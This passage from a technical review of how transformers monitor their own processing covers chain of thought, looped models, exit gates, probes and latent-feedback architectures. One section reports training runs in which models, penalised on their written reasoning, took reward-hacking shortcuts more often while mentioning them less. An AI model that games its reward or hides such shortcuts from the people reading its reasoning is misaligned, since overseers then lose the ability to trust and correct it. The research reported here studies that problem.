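A draft can also change the kind of recall that the model needs. In the Karpathy case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to recall a paper from a person's name, and whether it tried depended on how familiar the name was. Once the title of the ImageNet paper is in the text, a judging pass can start from the title, recall its authors (Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton), and check whether Karpathy is among them, which he is not. Recalling who wrote a famous paper is probably easier than recalling a suitable paper by a given author. But the same weights produce both the draft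 and the verdict, so if the model has stored the paper under Karpathy's name, both are likely to be wrong.

The results of Brzezinka and of Kumaran and colleagues also suggest that a finished answer supplies information that the question alone does not.

A model judging its own draft has no special access to how it wrote the draft, because reading the text produces the same hidden states as having just written it. Pasting the draft into a new conversation with the same model would therefore lose only the context that wasn't copied over.

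Free reasoning, the fourth procedure, can include drafts and judgements, but the model decides as it goes along when to make them. The four procedures compare as follows (the figures for drafting come from Cao and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used different questions):

| Procedure | Route from deep to shallow layers | What else it adds | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the prompt | None | Every word can attend to the whole prompt | Opus 4.5: 45% to 51% |
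| Filler tokens | None | More positions for parallel work | Opus 4.5: 45% to 51% |
| Drafting, then judging | The words of the draft | Recall that starts from the answer | Sonnet 4.6: 48% to 57%, with retries |
| Free reasoning | Every written token | Many steps in sequence | Opus 4.5: 45% to 91% |

Repeating the prompt adds little when a model can reason freely before answering. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped significantly in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no clear difference in the rest. They note that reasoning often begins by restating the request, which already gives the model a second copy of it.

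### How many written steps a model needs

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use circuit complexity to explain that writing $T$ steps raises the number of computations a transformer can perform in sequence from its depth to $T$.

A model probably cannot solve the S5 task of composing rearrangements in a single pass when the list is long, but the task becomes easy with written steps. After each move, the model writes down the current arrangement, so at the next step it only has to combine that arrangement with one more move. A few layers are enough for this, however long the list is, because the running result is stored in the text instead of being passed from layer to layer.

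What a model can compute depends on how the number of steps grows with the length $n$ of the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, collect the known results:

| Number of written steps | What a fixed transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to $n$ | Every problem that takes linear time, and none that needs more than about $n^2$ steps |
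| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a computer can compute |

The rows for linear and polynomial numbers of steps assume idealised attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions. The other rows also cover the softmax attention of real models, with numerical precision that grows slowly with input length.

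It may seem odd that a logarithmic number of steps adds nothing. The reason is that a circuit can try out all the possible texts at once. With a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ of 100,000 tokens and $\log_2 n$ steps, the number of possible chains is

$$|\mathcal{V}|^{\log_2 n} = n^{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|} \approx n^{16.6}$$

This number of chains is large but still polynomial in $n$. If the model always writes its most likely token, a circuit can check every chain in parallel, keep the one in which each token is what the transformer would have written next, and output the answer that follows from it. A wide enough circuit of constant depth can therefore do anything the model can do with these steps. With $n$ steps there are $|\mathcal{V}|^n$ chains, which is exponential in $n$, so this shortcut fails. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023)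 that a linear number of steps is enough for every regular language. Regular languages are the tasks that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading, and they include S5, which has 120 states.

The results for larger numbers of steps depend on using the text as a computer's memory. At each step, the transformer writes down a simulated machine's state, the symbol the machine stores and the direction it moves along its tape. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get the machine's current location, attends to the last step at which the machine was there, and copies the symbol stored at that step. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this lookup as the hard part of the proof.

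These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, not what training produces. They also concern the benefits of additional depth, but a signal computed in a late layer may need only a path back to earlier layers. When the model in the example writes "I am not sure of this date", it adds far too few tokens to extend the class of problems it can solve, but enough to make the result of layer 40 available to layers 10 to 15. Checking a doubtful date may take one sentence, while tracking its own assumptions through a long argument may require the model to write after every revision.

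### Answers that are readable before they are written

Token feedback helps only if the model writes the signal down, and often it does not. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (2026), from a company that studies the internals of neural networks, compared what two large reasoning models write with what their hidden states contain. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the questions were multiple choice. At points throughout the reasoning, the researchers estimated the model's final answer in three ways:

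- A probe predicted it from the hidden states so far.
- A prompt forced the model to stop and answer at once.
- A second language model read the reasoning so far and guessed where it was heading.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the best probes predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. Probes and forced answers were well above chance from the start, while the second model, which had only the text, lagged behind. On one history question, the probe gave the right answer a high probability before the prompt had ended, but the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and considered each option several times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

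These probes pooled information from all positions so far. Linear probes on a single token reached at most 32% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, so they could not reliably read the answer from one hidden state. Forced answering is better evidence that the model could use the information, because the model itself produced the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping as soon as the probe was 95% confident reduced token use by 68% on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it reduced token use by 33% with no loss of accuracy.

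On easy questions, much of the written reasoning adds little to the answer. This is mostly harmless for self-monitoring, because the signal is present from the start. But a model can have settled on an answer while its text suggests that the question is still open. The text would then give wrong information to a shallow layer that relies on it, as it would to a human reader. On the hard questions, where a model is most likely to make mistakes, the text matched the hidden states more closely.

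Outside observers can still inspect information that a model doesn't write down. Brauer and colleagues passed the hidden states at the filler positions through the unembedding, subtracted the average over many questions, and gave the 50 strongest tokens to a second language model. The second model's two best guesses included the hidden intermediate values in 82 to 94% of cases. A single number or name could express each intermediate value in these tasks. A vaguer state, such as a growing doubt, would be harder to recover this way.

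### Whether a "wait" marks a noticed error

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Aha" and change course, which looks like a late signal taking effect through the text. Goodfire used a probe to test whether these moments reflect the hidden states. In both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, responses where the probe was highly confident had half as many of these moments as less confident responses, which indicates that the moments at least partly reflect the hidden states.

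Within a response, though, individual moments such as a "Wait" did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. Some clearly did. On a question about Python, the model first leaned towards option B, then wrote at step 38 that Python 3 works differently, and the probe moved sharply to option C. But in general a "Wait" seems to be better evidence that the model is uncertain about the question than that it has just found a mistake. The probe tracked only the final answer, so it would also miss a correction that left the answer unchanged, such as a repaired step in a calculation.

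The results so far support the claims that reasoning models can revise an answer partway through and that they express more doubt when their hidden states are less settled. They don't measure how often the models catch their errors. The jump from 45% to 91% in Greenblatt's test doesn't measure this either, because a model that writes out its steps may avoid an error it would have made in a single pass, leaving nothing to correct. A correction rate would have to count how many mistakes in its reasoning the model goes on to fix and how many correct steps it changes for the worse.

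### When training removes the signal from the text

Whether a model writes down what its deep layers have computed depends on what its training rewards. Google gave an example in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon along with the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's approach. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google had found that a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

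The penalty changed the model's writing more than its behavior. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% rarer over the course of training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

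If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, then unmentioned shortcuts would have increased from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts after this training, but apparently in fewer words. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training pressure on a model's final output can also remove information from its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in simple environments that penalised a model only for admitting in its final output that it had cheated. The admission disappeared from the reasoning too, even when it was relevant to completing the task.

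Researchers discuss these results mainly because people read chains of thought to supervise models, but the same loss could also affect how a model monitors itself. If a deep layer represents that a solution is a shortcut and the model no longer writes this down, the shallow layers at later positions cannot receive it. Deeper layers can still read it from the KV cache, so the model may still act on it. Google measured what the model wrote and how often it took shortcuts, but these figures don't show whether the model became worse at correcting itself.

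Developers have found this kind of pressure hard to avoid. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

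## Running the same layers several times on one token

Written reasoning returns a deep layer's result to the shallow layers only if the model puts that result into words. A looped transformer has another way. It sends each token through the same layers several times before it predicts the next one. With $r$ counting the loops, the layer equation becomes

$$h_i^{r,\ell} = B_\ell\big(h_i^{r,\ell-1};\; h_1^{r,\ell-1}, \dots, h_{i-1}^{r,\ell-1}\big), \qquad h_i^{r+1,\,0} = h_i^{r,L}$$

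The first part is the ordinary layer. The second makes the last layer's output in one loop the first layer's input in the next.

Suppose a 48-layer model that runs four loops is asked the earlier question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". As before, layer 20 identifies John Lennon at the last token, and layers 10 to 15 store the fact about his wife.

1. In loop 1, layer 20 adds Lennon to the residual stream, too late for layers 10 to 15, and layers 21 to 48 carry him to the end of the loop.
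2. In loop 2, layer 1 receives a state that already contains Lennon. Layers 10 to 15 run again and can now retrieve Yoko Ono.

Information about the model's own processing could also pass from later layers to earlier ones in the next loop. If layer 40's output in loop 1 contains a signal that recall has failed, layer 5 can use that signal in computing its attention in loop 2.

The dependency rule still holds if depth counts every layer run, so that layer $\ell$ of loop $r$ has depth $(r-1)L + \ell$. The example model has 192 such steps. A signal from layer 40 in loop 1 has 152 steps ahead of it, including three more runs of layers 1 to 39. A signal that first appears at layer 40 in loop 4 has only eight, as in an ordinary 48-layer model. The next token's first loop normally reads only the keys and values from earlier tokens' first loops, so it can't use results from their later loops. A fixed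 number of loops gives the network a fixed depth, so the circuit bound on long S5 lists still applies.

### What loops cost and what they improve

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, the looped model that researchers have studied most closely for signs of self-monitoring. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion version has 48, and both run the whole stack four times. The developers began with eight loops but cut the number when training became unstable. The table gives the finished models' accuracy with fewer or more than four loops.

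| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), 1.4B base model | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| Olympiad problems, 2.6B reasoning model | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 39.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop. After the fourth, the model gets worse even though it has more computation and the same connections, because it never learned to use the extra loops.

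Four loops take about four times the computation of one pass and four times the memory for the KV cache, since each loop produces its own keys and values. Zhu and colleagues found that the 1.4B model could keep only the last loop's cache while generating text with almost no loss of accuracy on school word problems (78.85%, against 78.92% with the full cache). Keeping only the first loop's cache cut accuracy to 18.73%. When only the last loop's cache is kept, the first loop at a new token reads the last loop's keys and values from earlier tokens, which gives its shallow layers access to deep results from those positions. This connection barely changed accuracy, and the test doesn't show that the model gained anything from it.

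Other designs loop only part of the stack. Together AI, a cloud computing company, divides such models into a prelude $P$, a recurrent block $R$ and a coda $C$:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_r = R(s_{r-1}, e), \qquad \text{output} = C(s_T)$$

The block receives the prelude's output $e$ again in each of the $T$ loops, which keeps the original input from fading. A signal from late in the block can return to the start of the block but never to the prelude. Huginn, an open research model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a four-layer block this way, with an average of 32 loops per forward pass during training.

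Developers have since used looping in models meant for everyday work. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model small enough for a laptop, released on 20 November 2026. The model uses 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion parameters for any one token, or 5.4 billion weight activations counting repeated uses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of its 24 layers run three times, which makes 48 layer runs per token.

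Looping helps a model combine what it has stored, but does not let it store more facts. When Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, both looped and ordinary models stored about two bits per parameter. On nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, which the models had to evaluate without writing anything, two layers run six times reached 78.0% and three layers run four times reached 92.2%. Twelve separate layers, with the same amount of computation, reached 34.8%. One plausible reason is that separate layers have to learn the arithmetic rules again at each depth where they are needed, while a looped layer reuses the same rules on every pass.

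Larger models show a similar division. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of total depth, and that on basic reasoning tasks, depth from loops helped 1.19 times as much as depth from new layers. Thinking Machines Lab released a research version of its model that can run a variable number of loops. Running three loops instead of one raised its time horizon without written reasoning (roughly, how long a person would need for the tasks it can manage) from 16 to 37 seconds, but its scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve. On a benchmark of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it used in training, so the decline in Ouro is not inevitable.

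### A gate that decides when to stop

Ouro has a component that comes close to self-monitoring by design. After each loop $r$, an exit gate turns the hidden state into a probability $\lambda_r$ of stopping, and the model stops at the first loop where the accumulated probability reaches a threshold $q$:

$$\lambda_r = \sigma(w^\top h^{r} + b), \qquad C_r = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{r} (1 - \lambda_j) \ge q$$

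Here $h^r$ is the state at the end of the loop, $w$ and $b$ are the gate's trained weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the accumulated probabilities are 0.1, 0.55 and 0.82. With $q = 0.5$ the model stops after two loops, and with $q = 0.8$ it stops after three. The model never runs more than four loops.

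A gate trained only on prediction error ends up always choosing the last loop, so Zhu and colleagues added a training term that rewards spreading exits across the loops. In a second stage, they froze the rest of the model and measured how much each loop had reduced the error on each token. The gate learned to continue where the reduction exceeded a small threshold and to stop elsewhere. It therefore estimates whether the loop just completed was still helping, and the model continues or stops based on that estimate. This is both monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's terms, though narrow in scope.

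On MMLU, the 1.4B model with this gate reached about 66% at an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% for a gate without the second stage. Based on the scores in the table, mixing two and three loops at random would give about 63.6%, so the gate's choices added two or three percentage points. A simple rule that stopped when the hidden state had almost ceased to change came within one or two points of the trained gate. Kaplan had found the same kind of measure nearly useless between adjacent layers, but the change over a whole loop is evidently more informative.

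Later research raises doubts about whether the gate detects difficulty. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) found that Ouro's tokens mostly exit after two or three loops, depending on the threshold, and usually at about the same depth as their neighbours. If exits followed difficulty, their depth should vary more from one token to the next, since easy words often appear next to hard ones. The paper attributes this to the term that rewards spreading, because that term applies to each token separately.

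In another test, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) added noise to Ouro's initial hidden states. Weak noise made the models less certain of the next token in the first loops, as one would hope. But strong noise made them more certain than normal in every loop, and they settled on a token sooner. The gate's average exit probability hardly changed, although a useful monitor of the model's own processing should have reacted to a disturbance that large.

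Zhu and colleagues saw no significant gain from reinforcement learning, although it might teach a model to use its loops better. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) partly attributes this to fast text-generation software, which expects a fixed number of layers. But training with exactly four loops did not help either, so the software can't be the full explanation. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models this small had little left to gain after their earlier training.

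### Judging answers and noticing injected concepts

In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested whether loops help a model express what its hidden states contain. They ran four versions of Ouro with one to eight loops and had them judge whether solutions to math problems were correct and whether replies to users were safe. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the hidden states four fifths of the way through the layer stack.

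The models' stated judgements tended to improve with more loops, and the gap between them and the probes narrowed. But the gap narrowed partly because the probes slowly got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that looping may degrade the information in the hidden states. It may also move the information into a form that a linear probe can't decode. Half of the settings they tried also went beyond the four loops Ouro had in training.

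The paper calls the Ouro models' judgements self-verification, but the models were judging solutions written by a much larger Qwen model and replies taken from an existing dataset. A model can get better at checking mathematics it didn't write without learning anything about its own processing, so the improvement is weak evidence for self-monitoring.

Their second experiment bears on it more directly. They repeated Lindsey's concept injection with 50 concepts, adding each vector in one loop at a time. The models noticed injections more often the closer they came to the final loop, and they got better at naming the concept only when it was injected in the final loop. If a report only needed enough computation after the injection, early loops should have worked best.

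Later loops may erase the disturbance. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* found that Ouro contracts its initial hidden states at every level of added noise, which would fit this explanation. Success in the final loop may not involve much monitoring, since Gemma 3 27B also named concepts better the later they were injected. Chen and colleagues stress that they tested only one family of looped models and that better training might change the result.

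### A sign of correctness in the first 48 tokens

An outside observer can learn more from the hidden states in Ouro's loops than from the model's output. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a version of the 2.6B model with further reinforcement learning. He gave it 599 synthetic logic questions and sampled four answers to each. He then trained a probe on the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities of the tokens the model had written gave an AUROC of 0.515, little better than guessing.

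Much of that advantage reflects how hard the question is. The number of proof steps and the prompt length alone scored 0.686. Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 harder questions, using an analysis he had fixed in advance. Token probabilities and facts about the question together scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and everything combined 0.734. Adding the hidden states therefore raised the score by 0.053, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

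Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Across 73 such pairs, the probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. The states therefore contain information about how a particular attempt is going. However, a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of that information was also in the visible text. The probe succeeded mainly on pairs where the wrong answer would reach its conclusion sooner, so it may be detecting signs of a rushed answer. On school word problems, it ranked pairs correctly 53% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

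Kirin used looping to test when such information reaches the shallow layers. He chose a different task, in which a probe picks the best of several finished answers and guessing would succeed 28% of the time. A probe at layer 8 succeeded 40% of the time in the first loop, 56% in the second and 63% in the third. The third-loop score matched those of probes on the last layers in the fourth loop, which were 61 to 64%. The equation at the start allows for this, because layer 8 in the second loop runs after all 48 layers of the first.

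Layer 8 may only be passing on what the deep layers wrote into the residual stream one loop earlier, so the increase doesn't show that layer 8 itself computes the quality of an answer. A probe trained on the fourth loop also performed nearly as well on the first loop as one trained there, which suggests that the same information is present from the start but weaker. In Huginn, accuracy also rose, from 33% to 44% over eight loops. Similar probes work on ordinary transformers, so the signal can exist without looping.

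Kirin tried seven ways of putting such signals to use:

| Use | Result |
|---|---|
| Declining the answers that the probe scores lowest | Helped: 92.6% of the accepted answers were right, against 88.4% with surface features, when 70% were accepted |
| Choosing among four finished answers | Beat random choice, but length and format did about as well |
| Dropping weak branches of the computation | Inconclusive, because the branches rarely differed in outcome |
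| Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states | No consistent gain |
| Perturbing the computation to create new attempts | No gain over ordinary sampling |
| Giving some questions more loops than others | No robust gain over assigning the same loops at random |
| Briefly training adapters to respond to a direction | No clear gain |

Only the first use clearly helped, and in that case an outside program acted on the signal after the model had finished reasoning. No attempt to improve what the model wrote succeeded. The test of extra loops also included Ouro's own exit gate, which beat random assignment at only one setting. These were small experiments on a frozen model, some with only a few dozen questions, and a direction that predicts success may not cause it. Kirin's best guess is that training had not connected the directions he pushed along to the outcomes his probes predicted. The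 model could still use the signal in some way he did not test.

### When a looped model can use what it has recalled

In November 2026, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, examined how training affects the timing of recall. They trained small models with 11 layers and either four or eight loops on biographies of invented people, rewarding only the last loop's prediction. At every loop they measured how many bits of a fact, such as a person's birth city, a trained readout could recover:

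$$M(r) = H_0 - \mathrm{CE}(r)$$

Here $H_0$ is the entropy of the attribute (for example, 7.64 bits for one of 200 cities), and $\mathrm{CE}(r)$ is the readout's remaining prediction error in bits. The table shows the average number of loops needed to reach 95% of the final value.

| People in the training data | Four-loop model | Eight-loop model |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.99 | 3.86 |
| 50,000 | 2.98 | 5.53 |
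| 100,000 | 3.77 | 6.73 |

The more facts a model had stored, the later they became readable, although it recovered almost the same amount in the end. But the eight-loop models took nearly twice as many loops as the four-loop models for the same facts, evidently because they spread the work over the available loops. When Massoli and colleagues rewarded the prediction after every loop and gave each loop its own readout, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations tested. So the original models recalled facts late because their training hadn't rewarded earlier recall.

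Readable facts help self-monitoring only if later loops use them. To test this, Massoli and colleagues used another group's model, which runs four layers six times. It had been trained to follow chains of up to 13 stored facts without writing down intermediate results, and it answered at least 95% of new chains correctly. They took chains of ten facts and, at the start of one loop, replaced the part of the hidden state that identified the current entity with the corresponding part from another chain.

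For replacements at loops 2 to 5, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79 to 97% of cases. Random changes of the same size led to that answer in only 10 to 21%. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by another path, the model kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that later loops use what earlier loops retrieved, but it comes from one small model that could succeed in training only by using intermediate results, because it had just six loops of four layers.

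The same contrast appears in how reliable a model's early confidence is. Massoli and colleagues let the models trained on 100,000 people stop once their average confidence in the answer's tokens reached 50%. The models that had learned only from the last loop stopped after an average of 1.2 or 1.3 loops. They were right 4% of the time with four loops available and 1% with eight, compared with about 80% when they ran every loop. They were confident before they had recalled anything, partly because their output layer had never been trained to decode early states.

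The models trained at every loop behaved very differently. With a stricter threshold of 99%, the four-loop version reached it on none of the 35,874 questions it would get wrong, and the eight-loop version reached it on 7 of 34,533. On questions they would get right, they stopped after an average of 1.75 and 2.83 loops, respectively. They may have learned which kinds of fact they tend to get wrong, as some of the models that Yax and colleagues trained seem to have done, instead of checking each act of recall. Either way, both groups had the same connection from the last layer back to the first, and the difference came from what each loop was trained to do. Ordinary next-word prediction does not require a model to notice that its recall has failed and act on it.

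## Passing deep-layer states to the next token

A looped model has to run its layers again at every token to bring a deep result back to the shallow layers. During generation there is a cheaper way. The previous token's deep states are already finished, so an added connection can feed one of them into the shallow layers of the new token. In its simplest form, this latent feedback adds one term to the layer equation:

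$$h_i^{d} = B_d\big(h_i^{d-1};\; h_1^{d-1}, \dots, h_{i-1}^{d-1}\big) + W h_{i-1}^{s}, \qquad s > d$$

Here $s$ is the deep layer that supplies the state, $d$ is the shallower layer that receives it, and $W$ is a learned matrix.

The connection works because it starts at position $i-1$, where the model has already computed layer 40 by the time it reaches position $i$. If layer 40 feeds layer 5, computing layer 5 at position 101 requires layer 40 at position 100. That state depends on layer 5 at position 100, which requires layer 40 at position 99, and so on back to the first token, which receives no feedback. Feeding layer 5 from layer 40 at the same position would create the circular dependency described earlier, which only looping can resolve.

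The deep-layer state reaches the shallow layers one token late. In the Karpathy example, suppose layer 40 registers failed recall at the position where the model chooses "One". The signal reaches layer 5 only after "One" is in the text. But it arrives as a full vector, which the shallow layers could use to steer the rest of the sentence away from naming a paper.

### The Feedback Transformer

The Feedback Transformer, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2020, connects every layer to every earlier token. It combines the states of all layers at a position into one memory vector:

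$$m_i = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell\, h_i^{\ell}$$

The weights $w_\ell$ are learned and sum to one. At later positions, every layer attends to these memory vectors instead of states at its own depth, so even layer 1 can read what the last layer computed for any earlier token.

On the 100-statement programs described earlier, this design reached 99.1% accuracy with three variables and 92.6% with five, well above both the ordinary transformer and the LSTM. It keeps a memory vector for each token, so it can update its results at every step without the LSTM's memory limit.

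Training was slow because the hardware could no longer process all positions of a text at once. Fan and colleagues recovered some of the lost speed by using one set of keys and values for all layers, which saved memory and allowed larger batches, but the number of sequential steps still grew with the length of the text. More recent designs differ mainly in how they get around this limitation.

### Turbo Connection: processing tokens in groups

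Turbo Connection, by Tang and Lu, takes the feedback from $g$ tokens back instead of one:

$$h_i^{\ell} = B_\ell\big(h_i^{\ell-1};\; h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_{i-1}^{\ell-1}\big) + \alpha\, D\big(h_{i-g}^{s}\big)$$

$D$ is a learned linear map and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the connection. Tokens in a group of $g$ don't depend on each other's deep states, so the hardware can process them in parallel. Each model has 15 to 45 such connections, from several deep layers to several shallow ones.

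On sequences averaging 155 tokens, groups of four tokens needed about 39 successive runs, and each training step took 4.87 times as long as for an ordinary transformer. Groups of 16 needed ten runs, and each step took 1.36 times as long. But larger groups delay every deep-layer result by more tokens and shorten the longest path through the network.

Tang and Lu fine-tuned existing models with and without the feedback connections. On parity, Qwen3 1.7B reached 53.78% without them, barely better than guessing, and 100% with them. An ordinary transformer may still be able to compute parity, since the task lies within TC⁰ and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B reached 92.87% without feedback. The connections probably make a solution easier to find, because the model can keep a running result and update it as it reads. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with feedback on at most ten digits, remained perfect on sequences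 of up to 30.

Gains on ordinary reasoning were smaller. When the models answered school word problems without writing any steps, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 20.3% in Qwen3 1.7B and from 23.9% to 24.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. Strong connections could also lower accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B fell to 51% on parity with $\alpha = 100$ and groups of eight, far below its score without feedback.

### LIFT: borrowing the states from another model

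Tirosh and colleagues avoid the wait in their Latent Information Feedback Transformer (LIFT) by having a second model supply the states during training. The state that LIFT passes on is a shortened form of its next-token distribution:

$$s_{i+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{top}_k(o_i)/\tau\big)$$

Here $o_i$ holds the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary, $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps the 1,024 highest, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the probability spreads over them. At the next position, the model averages the embeddings of these candidates and merges the result with the embedding of the token in the text.

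During training, an ordinary pretrained transformer, called the teacher, processes the text and produces such a distribution at every position. LIFT can process all positions in parallel because its input at position 101 comes from the teacher's output at position 100 rather than LIFT's own. It learns to predict both the next token and the teacher's distribution. In the last tenth of training, it trains on its own states, and after training it runs without the teacher.

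The test used the S5 lists described earlier, with up to 16 moves in training. The first teacher was the ordinary transformer with eight times the training, which solved only 3% of lists with 12 moves. LIFT solved all the 12-move lists and about half of those with 16 moves, but failed on longer ones. When the teacher was a recurrent version of LIFT, trained slowly, one position at a time, LIFT solved 96% of lists with 32 moves and 65% with 64. Both versions had the same connection, but the states that passed through it in training determined whether the model learned a method that works on lists longer than those it trained on.

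In 1-billion-parameter language models, LIFT lowered perplexity from 19.79 to 18.81 on the same amount of text. An ordinary transformer with the same total training compute reached 19.17. Running LIFT with the feedback switched off raised its perplexity to 19.62, so most of the gain depended on the fed-back states. A model trained to match the teacher's distributions without feedback reached 19.40, so imitating the teacher also helps.

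LIFT's choice of state is a drawback for self-monitoring because a late signal survives only to the extent that it changes the probabilities of the next word. If the model gives "One" 60% and "I" 35%, the next position receives both figures even though the text contains only "One". But it receives nothing to show whether "I" got 35% because recall failed or for some other reason.

### Attention Latent Feedback: two parallel passes

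A third approach is to approximate the feedback by running the model over the text more than once. The first pass has no feedback. In the second, each position receives the deep states that the first pass computed at the previous position. Those states already exist, so the second pass can also process all positions in parallel. Each additional pass lets feedback travel one token further.

Xiong and colleagues used two passes to train Attention Latent Feedback (ALF), which they published on 3 December 2026. Counting attention and feed-forward parts as separate sublayers, the input of sublayer $\ell$ becomes

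$$\tilde x_i^{\ell} = (1-\rho_\ell)\, x_i^{\ell} + \rho_\ell\, c_i^{\ell} \sum_{k \ge \ell} \beta_i^{k \to \ell}\, M_k\, v_{i-1}^{k}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the ordinary input and $v_{i-1}^{k}$ is what sublayer $k$ produced at the previous token. The map $M_k$ adapts that output to its new use, and the weights $\beta$ come from an attention step over depth and sum to one. The share $\rho_\ell$, which is also learned, sets how much feedback enters, and $c_i^{\ell}$ matches its size to that of the ordinary input. Each sublayer can therefore choose among all outputs of the previous token from its own depth upwards. ALF also adds a projection of the previous token's final state to the new token's embedding.

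The researchers trained three mixture-of-experts models with 1.6 to 4.0 billion parameters normally for three quarters of the run. They then continued training each model on the same text in two versions, one with feedback and one without. ALF lowered the loss on unseen text by 0.022 to 0.024 nats per token, reducing perplexity by about 2%. In the largest model, average accuracy over 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. Reading comprehension and mathematics improved by about three points each, and factual knowledge by less than one. Feedback, like looping, therefore seems to help a model use information more than store it.

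The second pass raised total training compute by 25%. Without feedback, the smallest model would have needed 38% more text to match ALF's loss, so ALF was about 10% more compute-efficient at that size. But Xiong and colleagues report that using the extra 25% to train a larger ordinary model works about as well. Tirosh and colleagues compared 135-million-parameter models at equal compute and found that two feedback designs that train by repeated passes did worse than an ordinary transformer, while LIFT matched it. Latent feedback is therefore most attractive when text is scarce or when a model has to stay small to limit the compute needed to run it.

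### Which layer's state to pass on

The best state to pass to the next token may come from slightly before the last layer, even though the last layer's state is the most fully processed. Xiong and colleagues fed one block's state into the next token's input and varied only the block. The seventh of eight blocks worked best in one model and the eighth of ten in another, with a loss about 0.004 nats lower than with the last block. They ran each setting once, and the difference is only slightly above the 0.003 nats that they treat as meaningful.

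Their explanation is that the last layer's state is specialised for predicting the next token, which the next position already receives. Intermediate states may hold partial results that are no longer usable in the last layer. In other tests consistent with this, keeping only the most useful middle block preserved 40% of the contribution of ALF's sublayer feedback, compared with 21% for the top quarter of the blocks.

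Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, let training decide where feedback starts and ends. They gave Qwen3.5 4B a second residual stream $B$ beside the usual stream $A$. Each sublayer $f$ reads a mixture of the two and writes to both:

$$u = r_A A + r_B B, \qquad A \leftarrow A + f(u), \qquad B \leftarrow B + s_B\, f(u)$$

After the last layer, a rescaled copy of $B$ becomes the starting value of $B$ at the next token. The reading weight $r_B$ is zero when training begins, so the altered model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the reading weights peaked at layer 15 of 32 and the writing weights $s_B$ at layer 16. The writing weights were below 0.1 from layer 20 upwards.

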